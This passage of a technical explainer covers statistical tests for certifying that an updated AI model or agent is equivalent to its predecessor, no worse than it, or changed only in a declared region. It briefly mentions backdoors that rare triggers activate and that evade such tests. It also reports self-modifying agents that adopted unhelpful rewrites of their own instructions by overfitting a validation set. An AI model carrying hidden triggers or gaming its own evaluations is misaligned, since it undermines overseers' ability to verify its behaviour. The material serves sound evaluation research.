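D estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. If the systems are the same, replies match across systems as often as within them, and D is close to zero. Suppose the three averages are 12, 14 and 9 tokens, so D is 8. To check whether chance could easily produce an 8, the tester pools the replies, splits them at random into two new sets and recomputes D, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of these splits give 8 or more, the tester concludes that the systems differ. When the systems are identical, the tester will wrongly conclude this at most about 5% of the time.

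Counting matches position by position loses information about combinations of tokens. Gao and colleagues show that D depends only on how often each token occurs at each position. For example, a predecessor might produce the two-word replies "checked, paid" and "unchecked, refused" equally often, while its successor produces "unchecked, paid" and "checked, refused" equally often. Each word is as frequent at its position as before, so D is zero on average and would not reveal that the successor makes all its payments unchecked, however many replies were sampled. A score that counts only identical replies would reveal this, but a small sample of long replies may contain no identical pairs to count.

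Gao and colleagues tried the test with 25 prompts from Wikipedia and an average of ten replies to each, up to 50 tokens long. It detected quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits) and watermarking (hiding a statistical mark in the text) in a median of 77.4% of attempts. It also detected 42 steps of fine-tuning on a Llama model more than half the time, even when the training data was code and the test prompts were not. Results varied widely between models. The test detected 8-bit weights every time in Llama 3 70B, but only 8% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 6% in Gemma 2 9B. Its false-alarm rates for those two smaller models were about 5% and 6%.

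In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 versions of four Llama models that nine companies were serving, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some versions were about as far from Meta's weights as a different model would have been. The distance D was only moderately correlated with the difference in accuracy on a set of coding problems, so it is a poor measure of harm.

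*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports weaker results. When a provider secretly used quantized versions of smaller models, the test detected this less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%. Differences in serving software could also produce a large distance between two copies of the same model. An alarm would then be technically correct, since the outputs differ, but it would mislead a user who wants to know whether the weights have changed.

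### Betting that behaviour has changed

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test one aspect of behaviour at a time. The developer supplies a program that scores each reply from 0 to 1, for example by how toxic it is. The test looks for evidence that the distribution of these scores has changed by more than a tolerance ε.

It gathers this evidence as winnings in a series of bets. The tester starts with a wealth of 1. Both systems answer each new prompt, and the scoring program gives a score b to the predecessor's reply and b′ to the successor's. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. The tester then multiplies the wealth by

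(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

The network is trained to give high values to scores typical of the predecessor and low values to scores typical of the successor, so the wealth grows if the network can tell them apart. The distance between the systems is the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network can achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the average factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never more than 1, so the wealth doesn't grow on average, whichever network is used. Ville's inequality states that a wealth which starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a δ probability of ever reaching 1/δ. The test therefore reports a change when the wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 5%. The test is anytime-valid, meaning the tester can check the wealth after every prompt and stop at any time without raising the error probability.

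If φ(b) − φ(b′) were 0.1 on every prompt, the wealth would pass 20 after 32 prompts with ε = 0, and after 67 with ε = 0.05. Real differences vary from prompt to prompt, and the network first has to learn what to bet on. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models to undo their safety training, then tested for changes in toxicity with ε = 0. With 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. The test raised false alarms less than 5% of the time when both sets of replies came from the same model.

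The distance has no natural unit, so it's hard to say how much change a tolerance of 0.01 would permit. Richter and colleagues based their tolerances on changes that a developer might consider harmless. For example, changing Llama 3's sampling settings moved its toxicity scores by a distance of 0.0038. With ε set to that value and 4,000 prompts, the test flagged all five versions that they had fine-tuned on collections of ordinary tasks. The version trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences had become more toxic than one that someone had deliberately tuned to refuse less.

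For translation, they set ε to 0.0072, the change caused by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from Aya 23, a multilingual model, within 100 prompts in nearly every attempt. Aya translated better, averaging 0.30 against Llama's 0.17 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The test would therefore have flagged a switch from Llama to Aya even though the switch improved translation.

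### Three difficult cases

The readings of "behaves the same" come apart when the shop applies them to particular successors.

- *Failures on other requests.* The predecessor pays unchecked when a customer pastes in an order confirmation, which happens in 0.02% of requests. The successor handles those correctly but pays unchecked on another 0.02%, all of them gift orders.
- *A safer successor.* The predecessor pays unchecked on 0.05% of requests. The successor never does, and otherwise behaves identically.
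- *One request in ten million.* The successor pays unchecked on a single kind of request, which makes up one in ten million and which the predecessor handles correctly.

| Reading | Failures on other requests | A safer successor | One request in ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | Different | Different | Different |
| Equal distributions | Different | Different | Different |
| Distributions within 0.1% | Same | Same | Same |
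| Equal rate of unchecked payments | Same | Different | Different |

The successor's failures on gift orders matter because the shop may have adapted to the predecessor's failures. If an employee reviews every request that contains a pasted confirmation, the predecessor's mistakes never reach the bank, but the successor's mistakes on gift orders will. If the score in the test of Richter and colleagues only records whether a payment was unchecked, the test can't detect this change even with unlimited prompts, because both agents produce the same distribution of scores. The test of Gao and colleagues compares replies to the same prompt, so it could detect the change if the prompts included gift orders. A more direct test runs both agents on the same requests and measures the disagreement rate, which is how often their decisions differ.

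The more runs the shop pays for, the more likely a test for equality is to detect that the safer successor differs from its predecessor. The shop would then reject an agent that is better in every respect. A test for non-inferiority avoids this because it checks only whether the successor is worse by more than the tolerance.

A sample of 3,000 runs has only a 0.03% chance of including the request that comes up once in ten million, and even ten million runs would miss it 37% of the time. No other test based on ordinary samples can do much better. At 10,000 requests a day, the shop would see the failure about once in 2.7 years and might reasonably accept it, but a provider with a thousand times the traffic would see it about once a day. The minimal probability assumption would not help either of them, because setting a lower limit of, say, one in a million means assuming that such a successor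 does not exist.

### When a test finds no difference

In an equality test, δ limits the probability of declaring two identical systems different, but not the probability of overlooking a difference. A tester who collected only two replies from each system would hardly ever report a difference, whether or not one existed.

The strength of a negative result as evidence therefore depends on how often the test detects the change in question. At the median detection rate that Gao and colleagues found, the test gives a negative result for 22.6% of altered models and about 95% of unaltered ones, so a negative result is about four times as likely if nothing has changed. For Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights, the figures are 92% and 95%, so a negative result is almost no evidence that the model is unchanged.

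If the betting test has not detected a difference, this means only that the wealth has stayed below 1/δ. The network may still be learning, the change may be within the tolerance, or the scoring program may not measure what changed. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed to find highly isolated changes such as backdoors, where a rare trigger sets off behaviour that ordinary prompts never produce. When the copying tests of Larsen and Skou detect no difference, the result can support a claim that the systems behave the same, but only because their assumption rules out the smallest differences in advance.

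To certify that two systems behave alike, the shop has to assume that they differ by more than a tolerance and look for evidence against that assumption. For a listed property, it can use the intervals it already has. If neither agent fails in 3,000 runs, a 97.5% Clopper–Pearson upper limit for each puts both failure probabilities below 0.123%, with joint confidence of 95%. The probabilities then differ by less than 0.123 percentage points. More runs would lower this figure but never bring it to zero, so sampling can certify equality only up to a tolerance.

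## Certifying that the successor is no worse

The shop wants its new refund agent to give shorter replies, so the agent need not behave like the old one in every way. The shop needs to know only that the new agent does not handle refunds worse. Similarly, a new drug with fewer side effects can replace the standard drug if it works nearly as well. Statisticians call this criterion non-inferiority.

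Let Δ be the successor's failure probability minus the predecessor's. Non-inferiority is the claim that Δ is at most ε, so the tolerance is now the largest acceptable increase in the failure rate. Δ has no lower limit, so a successor that fails less often than its predecessor can pass.

A non-inferior successor can still be bad if the predecessor was bad. The shop therefore keeps its absolute limit of 0.1% on unchecked payments. It uses the comparison for a second property, that the customer receives the correct amount (zero if the claim is invalid), because it is satisfied with the predecessor's record there.

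### Three rules for releasing an update

Test runs give the shop an estimate of Δ, written Δ̂, and a standard error σ, which measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true value. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, distinguish three ways to decide from these two numbers. Stated for failure rates, with 95% confidence and normally distributed errors, they are:

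- *Point estimate*: release if Δ̂ ≤ ε.
- *No detected harm*: release if Δ̂ − 1.645σ ≤ ε.
- *Non-inferiority certificate*: release if Δ̂ + 1.645σ ≤ ε.

The second rule blocks an update only if the data show that it is too harmful. A developer who releases a model because the tests "found no significant regression" is using this rule. The rule limits how often good successors are blocked, but not how often bad ones are released. The third rule does limit how often bad successors are released, because it requires the whole margin of error to fit within the tolerance.

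Zhang and colleagues give an example in which an update lowers a score by 20 points, the tolerance is 5 points and σ is 10 points. The second rule releases this update 55.8% of the time, and the third rule releases it 0.083% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for more and less precise tests.

| Standard error | Point estimate | No detected harm | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.1% | 8.8% | under 0.001% |
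| 10 points | 6.7% | 55.8% | 0.08% |
| 20 points | 22.7% | 81.5% | 0.8% |

Noise makes the second rule easier to pass because it widens the margin that the rule subtracts. As σ grows without limit, the rule's chance of releasing the harmful update approaches 95%, while the certificate's approaches 5%. A developer can therefore improve the odds of passing the second rule by testing less.

Zhang and colleagues keep the predecessor when there isn't enough evidence to certify the successor. This can't violate the tolerance, because the predecessor is no worse than itself.

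### Paired runs

The certificate rewards a small σ. The shop can shrink σ without more runs by giving both agents the same requests. For one request, let S be 1 if the successor fails and 0 if it passes, and let P be the same for the predecessor. Then

Var(S − P) = Var(S) + Var(P) − 2 Cov(S, P).

The covariance is positive if the two agents tend to fail on the same requests. Pairing then removes the noise from some requests being harder than others.

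Suppose the shop runs both agents on 10,000 requests, and an employee works out the correct amount for each.

| | Predecessor passes | Predecessor fails |
|---|---|---|
| Successor passes | 9,879 | 9 |
| Successor fails | 12 | 100 |

The successor failed 112 times and the predecessor 109 times, so the estimated difference Δ̂ is 0.03 percentage points. In 1947 Quinn McNemar published a test for paired results like these that uses only the discordant pairs, the ones that exactly one system fails. There are 21 here, 12 failed by the successor and 9 by the predecessor. If the systems were equally good, each was equally likely to be the one that failed a discordant pair, and a split at least this uneven would occur 66% of the time, so the difference is far from significant.

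That does not show that the successor is good enough. The variance of S − P is about 0.0021, so σ is 0.046 points and the 95% upper bound on Δ is 0.03 + 1.645 × 0.046, or about 0.105 points. The shop can therefore certify a tolerance of 0.002 (0.2 points) but not 0.0005 (0.05 points), although both of the other rules would release the successor at 0.0005. If the proportions in the table stayed the same, the shop would need about 142,000 pairs to certify 0.0005.

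Exact limits provide a check on this result, since the normal approximation is unreliable for rare events. The 97.5% Clopper–Pearson upper limit for the share of requests that only the successor fails is 0.210%, and the lower limit for the share that only the predecessor fails is 0.041%. Δ is therefore at most 0.17 percentage points, with joint confidence of 95%. This bound is looser but leads to the same two decisions.

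If the shop ran each agent on a separate set of 10,000 requests and the failure rates stayed the same, the variance would be ten times as large. The upper bound would be 0.27 percentage points, so the shop couldn't certify even the tolerance of 0.002. Pairing helps less when the agents themselves are very random, because the covariance comes only from what the two runs share.

### Wald's comparison of two probabilities

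Besides his sequential test of one probability, Wald found a way to compare two probabilities without estimating either. David, Larsen and colleagues, in *Statistical Model Checking for Networks of Priced Timed Automata*, built this comparison into UPPAAL-SMC, a statistical model checker for systems with clocks and costs. One intended use was to compare a program with a later version of itself. UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries* still lists the comparison among the tool's functions.

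The tool draws one run from each system and ignores the pair if both runs pass or both fail. Among the remaining pairs, the successor is the one that failed with probability u/(1 + u), where

u = [p_S / (1 − p_S)] / [p_P / (1 − p_P)]

is the ratio of the two systems' odds of failure. A question about two unknown probabilities thus becomes a question about one coin, and Wald's sequential test can answer it. The user chooses two values of u with an indifference region between them, for example 1 and 1.5.

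This tolerance is relative, so an increase in the failure rate from 0.01% to 0.015% counts about the same as one from 1% to 1.5%, although the second harms a hundred times as many customers.

The test can take very long if the two systems nearly always give the same outcome. David and colleagues therefore added a second test, which stops the comparison and reports "indifferent" once it accepts that the outcomes agree with at least a chosen probability. This verdict is risky when failures are rare. Systems with failure rates of 0.01% and 0.1% agree in 99.9% of pairs, so the tool could report "indifferent" although one fails ten times as often as the other.

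The two runs in each pair are also independent, with separately drawn inputs. With the failure rates in the refund example, 10,000 independent pairs would contain about 219 discordant pairs instead of 21. Most of them would be discordant only because one agent happened to draw a harder request.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

A tester who pays for each pair would like to check the results as they come in and stop when they are clear. Doing this with an ordinary test raises the risk of a false alarm. A two-sided 5% test applied ten times, after each tenth of the data, has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. An anytime-valid test avoids this problem, and the betting method that Richter and colleagues used for shifts in behaviour also works for paired failures.

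*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses it to decide whether an agent should keep a change to its own instructions. The test skips every problem that both versions solve or both fail. On each remaining problem, it bets half its wealth that the new version is the one that succeeded, so its wealth rises or falls by half. As before, the wealth starts at 1, and the agent adopts the change if it reaches 20 (for δ = 5%), which takes at least eight wins. If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of a mistaken adoption to 5%.

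This is a test for improvement. A successor that is exactly as good as its predecessor passes at most 5% of the time, which makes the test unsuitable for a shop that only wants shorter replies. The shop can build the tolerance into the bet instead. After each pair, it multiplies the wealth by

1 + ½(ε − (S − P)).

If Δ is at least ε, the average factor is at most 1, so Ville's inequality applies again. With ε = 0.002, a pair with equal outcomes multiplies the wealth by 1.001, a failure by the successor alone by 0.501, and a failure by the predecessor alone by 1.501. The 10,000 pairs in the example give

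1.001^9979 × 0.501^12 × 1.501^9 ≈ 208,

well above 20, so the shop can issue the certificate. With ε = 0.0005, the same pairs leave a wealth of about 0.11. Pairs with equal outcomes, which McNemar's test ignores, are the main evidence for non-inferiority, because they show how seldom the successor can do additional harm.

Because this bet allows stopping early, it needs 2,998 pairs to certify a tolerance of 0.002 when no discordant pair occurs, whereas a plan with a fixed number of pairs needs 1,497.

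A tester can also run a bet against every possible value of Δ at once and discard each value whose bet has reached its threshold. The remaining values form an interval that changes with each new pair, and the sequence of intervals is called a confidence sequence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true Δ lies in every interval, so the tester may stop at any time and report the current one.

### Labelling only the disagreements

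In the refund example, an employee had to work out the correct amount for all 10,000 requests. Such verified answers, or labels, often cost more than the runs. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) presents DISCERN, a procedure that avoids most of this work.

It relies on the disagreement rate ρ, the share of inputs on which the two systems give different decisions. Where both agents pay the same amount, both are right or both are wrong, so the request contributes nothing to Δ. If each decision causes a loss between 0 and B, then

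|Δ| ≤ Bρ.

B is 1 for a property that a run either satisfies or violates. The shop can measure ρ without labels by running both agents and comparing what they pay.

DISCERN's first tier does only this. It keeps a confidence sequence for ρ and certifies the successor once the upper confidence limit on Bρ falls below the tolerance. Suppose the two agents paid different amounts on 30 of the 10,000 requests: the 21 discordant pairs and 9 others where both amounts were wrong. In a test with a fixed number of runs, the exact 95% upper limit on ρ would be 0.41%, so the shop could certify the successor at a tolerance of 0.5 points before the employee had checked any requests.

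For a stricter tolerance, the second tier labels a random sample of the disagreements. A disagreement selected with probability π is counted 1/π times, which keeps the estimate of Δ correct on average. Another model may set π for each case, for instance to favour suspicious ones. Balachandran proves that even a hostile model can't invalidate the result, as long as π never falls below a fixed minimum and never depends on the correct answer. A shop that checks a request because the customer complained would break the second condition.

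The tier maintains an anytime-valid confidence sequence for Δ. It declares the update safe, meaning non-inferior, when the upper end falls below ε, and declares a regression when the lower end rises above 0. If Δ lies between 0 and ε, both verdicts are true, and the procedure issues whichever it establishes first.

The number of labels grows roughly as ρ²/ε². The variance of the paired difference is at most about ρ, so the procedure needs on the order of ρ/ε² inputs to measure Δ to within ε. The two systems disagree on only a share ρ of these inputs, which leaves about ρ²/ε² to label. Balachandran also proves that no method can do much better in the hardest cases. With ρ = 2%, ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, any method that reliably passes harmless updates needs at least about 212 labels on average. A method that does not compare the two systems' decisions on unlabelled inputs needs at least about 10,600.

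Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of models by replaying more than 14,000 streams of inputs. At a tolerance of 1%, DISCERN certified 56% of the harmless updates without any labels. Those that disagreed with their predecessors too often for the first tier needed a median of 327 labels, against 2,906 when the tester labelled every input. In the main set of 4,290 streams, the confidence sequence excluded the true Δ only once, and the procedure never raised an alarm on an update that was no worse than its predecessor.

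The experiments support the saving better than the exact formula. The number of labels rose in proportion to ρ instead of its square, because the formula's lower-order term, ρ/ε, still dominated at a tolerance of 1%. Most of the pairs were also simple classifiers, many of which hardly disagreed. Seventy pairs were fine-tuned language models, but these had at most 1.4 billion parameters and only classified text. The medical fine-tuning described earlier changed 9.9% of a model's decisions on other subjects, so the first tier could certify it only at a tolerance of about 10 percentage points or more.

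The bound |Δ| ≤ Bρ holds only if the same decision always causes the same loss. This excludes losses that depend on a model's internal scores, such as how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. It also excludes the quality of a chat reply as judged by people or another model, and the preference scores that developers use to train chatbots. Balachandran extends the bound to losses that change smoothly with a numerical output, which covers some measures of calibration, but leaves judged free text as an open problem.

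The shop's original property doesn't fit the scheme either. Two agents can pay the same amount when only one of them has checked the order, so equal payments don't imply equal verdicts. For this property, however, a program checks the logs, so labeling takes no effort, and the shop needs to reduce the number of runs instead.

### Requiring every slice to pass

An average can hide worse performance on one group of requests, as it did for the earlier successor whose failures moved to gift orders. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the inputs into slices, such as languages or types of order, and require the successor to be non-inferior in each.

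This joint test can use the full 5% error probability for each slice, although testing many claims usually calls for a stricter one. If the successor is too bad in some slice, the procedure can release it only if that slice passes by mistake, which happens with probability at most δ. Requiring the other slices to pass too can only make release less likely. This holds even if the results in different slices are correlated.

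In their main simulation, Zhang and colleagues set a tolerance of 0.02 on the average score and drew 512 examples per slice. A harmful successor scored 0.022 worse than its predecessor in one slice and 0.08 better in all others. A safe successor scored 0.01 better everywhere. They repeated each test 20,000 times.

| Slices | Harmful successor released, no detected harm | Harmful successor released, joint test | Safe successor released, joint test |
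|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 2.9% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 98.9% | 2.6% | 69.4% |
| 32 | 99.7% | 2.6% | 23.9% |

The rule of no detected harm gets worse with more slices because the usual correction for multiple tests requires stronger evidence of harm in each slice. The harmful successor exceeded the tolerance by only a tenth, so releasing it would have done little damage. But with 32 slices, the rule would release a successor about a third of the time even if it was 0.05 worse in one slice, which is two and a half times the tolerance.

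The last column shows that the safe successor seldom passes the joint test on all 32 slices, even though it passes a single slice 96% of the time. With 2,048 examples per slice, it passed all 32 in almost every trial.

Small slices are the hardest to certify. If gift orders make up 1% of requests, the shop's 10,000 pairs include about 100 of them. Even if the successor never fails alone on these, the 95% upper limit on its rate of failing alone in that slice is 3%, far above a tolerance of 0.2 points.

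### Choosing among several candidates

A developer usually trains many candidates and picks one. If the developer uses the same data to pick the candidate and to certify it, the stated confidence no longer holds. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed, tested each at δ = 5%, and released any that passed. The procedure released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials. The simulated candidates had independent scores, whereas versions of one real model tend to succeed and fail together, so the rate of wrongly released models would probably rise less in practice.

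Dividing δ by the number of candidates reduced the false releases to 3.0%. The developer can also test the candidates in an order fixed beforehand and stop at the first failure, without dividing δ. The simplest remedy is to choose one candidate using separate development data and certify only that one. If it fails, the next attempt needs fresh data or a plan that allowed for another attempt from the start.

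In practice, selecting updates by validation score can let through many that bring no improvement. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined small prediction models, including clinical ones, whose developer accepts the best candidate whenever its validation score is higher than the current model's. Across five datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement on held-out data. Among updates with an apparent gain of at most half a point, the share was 38% to 64%. The overall shares fell to 1.7% or less when the developer chose each update on one part of the data, judged it on another, and required a lower bound on the gain to exceed a fixed margin.

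Agents that modify themselves can repeat the same mistake without supervision. ZayxShawn let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored higher on the same 40 problems. On a set of school mathematics problems where no real improvement was available, the agents still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and a separate check found no benefit in 72% to 100% of them. The weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. With the betting test, the agents adopted fewer than one change per run on average. There were few runs, however. The 5% limit also applies to each candidate separately, so false adoptions can still accumulate over a long run.

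### A study that always kept the predecessor

Zhang and colleagues also tried their full procedure on real networks that recognise handwritten digits, with each of the ten digits as a slice and a tolerance of 3 percentage points. Further training on all ten digits raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9% in one version of the study, while further training on only five digits lowered it to 73.0% in another. The candidates were blends of the old and new weights, and in both versions their average accuracy was about as high as the predecessor's or higher. The procedure still kept the predecessor in all ten runs.

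The test had almost no power because it used only about 36 cases per digit. Zhang and colleagues used a Hoeffding bound, which gives a margin of 41 points for so few cases. A candidate would have had to score about 38 points better than the predecessor on every digit, which is impossible when the predecessor is already right more than 90% of the time. They calculate that about 6,658 cases per digit would be needed just to bring the margin below 3 points.

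Much of that number comes from using a bound that ignores how often the two networks agree. An exact upper limit on the share of cases that only the successor gets wrong would need 99 cases per digit if no such errors occurred. But 36 cases would still be too few, because the limit would be 8% even with no such errors.

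## Certifying that only the declared behaviour changed

A successor can be non-inferior, failing no more often than its predecessor, and still decide many requests differently. A developer who changes one rule may want decisions the rule doesn't cover to stay the same. Suppose the shop stops refunding the postage on returned clothes, which make up 20% of requests, and fine-tunes its refund agent accordingly. The successor should often pay less than before on clothes and the same as before on everything else.

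### Leakage outside a declared region

Usama and Qadir designed a certificate for updates of this kind. Before training, the developer declares a region of inputs on which the update may change decisions. The leakage, λ, is the probability that the two systems decide differently on an input drawn from outside the region. The certificate states that λ is at most a tolerance ε.

The disagreement rate ρ, which counts changed decisions on all inputs, cannot do this job. If the region receives a share m of all inputs, and the systems disagree on a share λ_in of the inputs inside it, then

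ρ = m λ_in + (1 − m) λ.

Suppose the new rule changes the payment on 60% of clothes requests and on nothing else. Leakage is then zero, but ρ is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. A test of overall disagreement would need a tolerance of at least 12% to pass this successor. It would then also pass a successor that did not apply the new rule and changed the payment on 15% of non-clothes requests, since 0.8 × 0.15 is also 12%.

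Accuracy tests can miss such changes because gains and losses cancel. This happened in the medical fine-tuning of Qwen described earlier, where 7.7% of the decisions on other subjects switched between right and wrong. Leakage counts every switch, including improvements, so the certificate shows where an update changed the model's decisions but not whether it made them better.

### Why the region must be fixed before training

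A developer could report zero leakage by drawing the region after training to cover exactly the inputs whose decisions had changed, or by declaring all inputs as the region. Usama and Qadir therefore report the region's share of traffic with every certificate, and fix the region before training with the cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, mentioned earlier. The hash is a short code computed from the region's description, and anyone can recompute it once the developer reveals that description. A developer could still commit to five different regions and reveal only the one with the best result, so an auditor needs the full list of commitments.

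The region can be a fixed rule, such as "the order contains clothes", or a written description that a language model applies to each input, sometimes wrongly. In the study, a Qwen model acting as judge recognised only 63–77% of the inputs that belonged to the declared subjects. Such misses make the certificate stricter, because intended changes count as leakage. Wrongly placing inputs inside the region is more serious, because changes on them go uncounted. The developer has to add the share of traffic wrongly placed there to the bound, and people must check a sample to estimate that share.

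### Certifying leakage without labels

To measure leakage, the operator sends copies of incoming requests to the successor and compares its decisions with the predecessor's, without acting on the successor's answers. Measuring leakage, like measuring the overall disagreement rate, requires no labels. The inputs must again be drawn independently from the operational distribution and must not have been used to train or select the successor.

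The test is anytime-valid and works by betting, like the ones described earlier. It divides a starting wealth of 1 into ten bets, with half on zero leakage and the rest spread evenly over nine rates between zero and ε. After each unchanged decision, it multiplies the bet on rate q by (1 − q)/(1 − ε), and after each changed decision by q/ε. One changed decision therefore reduces the bet on zero leakage to zero, but not the other nine. For δ = 5%, the operator issues the certificate when the total reaches 20.

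With a tolerance of ε = 2%, a successor with no leakage passes after 172 inputs from outside the region. Usama and Qadir prove that any valid procedure that reliably passes such a successor needs about 149 inputs on average. In their simulations, a successor with 1% leakage needed a median of 1,070 inputs. A confidence sequence takes roughly twice as many, but it certifies every tolerance at once.

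### How far ordinary updates leaked

Usama and Qadir measured leakage on Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. As traffic they used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, and they took a model's decision to be the option letter to which it gave the highest probability. They updated the models by LoRA (which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged), full fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning and direct editing of stored facts.

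Only about 7–36% of the decisions changed by the LoRA updates for medicine, law and a news-filing policy were inside the declared region. The medical update to Qwen, for example, changed 22.1% of medical decisions and 9.9% of the others. Because the others made up more than four-fifths of the traffic, they accounted for two-thirds of all changes. No ordinary LoRA update received a certificate, even at a tolerance of 5%. The main exception among the methods was reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers, where leakage was only 0.8–2.0% in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, which already solved most of those problems.

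The policy update shows how a narrow change can spread. It trained the models to file science and technology news under business, and the share filed that way rose by 83 percentage points. In the training data, business was always option C and science and technology was always option D. Outside the region, 82–84% of the changed answers moved to C and none moved to D, so the models had partly learned to prefer the letter C. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options during training, Qwen's leakage fell from 21.8% to 7.9%.

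A description of the update's subject did not help predict which other decisions would change. For the medical and legal updates, the predecessor's uncertainty predicted these changes much better. When its two best options were almost tied, the decision changed 50–60% of the time, compared with less than 1% when one option was far ahead.

### Leakage and divergence from the predecessor

Across 256 trained variants, leakage rose with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' option probabilities outside the region. If the predecessor gives option i the probability p_i and the successor gives it p′_i, the divergence on one question is

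KL = Σ p_i ln(p_i / p′_i),

which is zero when the probabilities are equal. The rank correlation between average divergence and leakage was 0.94, where 1 would mean that both put the variants in the same order.

The link follows from Pinsker's inequality, which states that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(KL/2). If the predecessor gives option A a probability of 50% and option B 30%, the gap g is 0.2. For B to overtake A, the two probabilities must move by a total of at least 0.2, so the total variation distance between the predecessor's distribution and the modified system's is at least g/2. The decision can therefore change only if KL is at least g²/2, here 0.02. The share of questions that meet this condition is an upper bound on leakage.

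Among variants with less than 6% leakage, the only ones with a chance of being certified, the correlation falls to 0.74, while the bound from the gap still ranks them with a correlation of 0.89. A developer can compute that bound on unlabelled questions before the audit. Of the 99 variants for which it was below 10%, 93 leaked less than 5%. The bound is therefore a good way to discard hopeless candidates, though the audit is still necessary.

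### Anchoring to the predecessor's decisions

If leakage follows divergence, training can limit leakage by penalising divergence. Anchoring does this by adding a penalty to the training objective, equal to the average KL divergence from the predecessor on a sample of unlabelled prompts, multiplied by a weight. The table gives the leakage of LoRA updates with and without this penalty.

| Update | Region's share of questions | Qwen 7B, ordinary | Qwen 7B, anchored | Llama 8B, ordinary | Llama 8B, anchored |
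|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 18.4% | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal | 11.1% | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| News policy | 8.9% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

Part of the improvement in the last row comes from removing the preference for option C. Anchoring cut leakage to about a quarter of that in the update trained on shuffled options.

With a stronger penalty where necessary, all six anchored updates qualified for a certificate at 5% after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled questions, and new training runs did so again on questions that Usama and Qadir had set aside. A tolerance of 5% is still generous, since it would allow up to 400 changed payments a day if the shop received 8,000 daily requests about goods other than clothes.

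Simpler remedies did worse on the policy update. Keeping only a quarter of the weight change, for instance, left 4.4–7.5% leakage across the medical and policy updates and roughly halved the intended policy change. Anchoring preserved large intended changes but reduced a small one. Ordinary training improved Qwen's medical accuracy by 2.8 points, but anchored training improved it by only 1.5 to 2.2. Anchoring also suppresses helpful side effects, such as the medical update's small gain in accuracy on other subjects.

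The anchor prompts must also have the same format as the real traffic, and a penalty on general chat text left leakage at 8.4–30.0%. Fully fine-tuned models passed certification only at the smallest learning rate (the size of each training step) that Usama and Qadir tried. Anchored Mistral models failed the 5% test in most orderings of the audit questions.

Average leakage can also hide a near-complete change in one slice of the inputs, so such a slice needs its own certificate. One anchored update, trained only on false facts about certain subjects, leaked 5.3% overall on Qwen, but it changed about nine in ten answers about related subjects, which should have stayed the same.

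### The self-disagreement floor

Leakage tests also count differences that have nothing to do with the update. Regrouping requests can alter an unchanged model's answers, because batch size affects how the hardware rounds intermediate results. When two options are nearly tied, the rounding can change which one the model picks. Usama and Qadir call the resulting rate of changed decisions the self-disagreement floor. No certificate based on raw decisions can have a tolerance below this floor.

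The floor rises with the length of the output, because one changed token can alter everything after it. The table gives the share of changed decisions or answers for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, with the medical and policy updates.

| Output | Unchanged model, other batch size | Ordinary update | Anchored update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter | under 1% | 9.9–30.5% | 1.1–5.2% |
| Final answer to a mathematics problem | 4.0–6.8% | 8.0–16.1% | 4.1–12.5% |
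| Short factual answer | 4.6–5.2% | 31–61% | 9.8–26.4% |
| Open-ended chat reply | 11.4–21.4% | 42.2–51.3% | 23.3–31.9% |

For factual answers and chat, a change counts only if a larger Qwen model judged it to be substantive. Usama and Qadir did not compare the model's judgments with people's, so its mistakes may account for an unknown part of the results in the last two rows.

No update qualified for a certificate for open-ended chat, even at a tolerance of 10%. Giving both systems identical batches doesn't solve the problem, because almost any change to the weights disturbs the calculation. A tiny random change that taught the models nothing altered the substance of 23–28% of their replies. On Qwen, the anchored updates did about as well as this random change. Usama and Qadir suggest using software whose results don't depend on the batch, or certifying the excess over the floor.

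The shop can avoid much of this by comparing the amount paid and ignoring the wording. But its agent takes many steps to reach that amount, so the floor may be closer to the one for mathematics answers than to the one for option letters. The shop can measure the floor by running the predecessor twice on the same requests.

### What regulators require for declared changes

Two sets of rules already let developers declare changes in advance. In the United States, medical device makers generally need new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lifts this requirement for changes consistent with a predetermined change control plan that the agency has already authorised.

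The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a change control plan into a description of the modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol includes acceptance criteria that the maker sets in advance. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from several other sites. These are recommendations, and they cover both automatic and manual updates. The current edition (2025) keeps the three parts.

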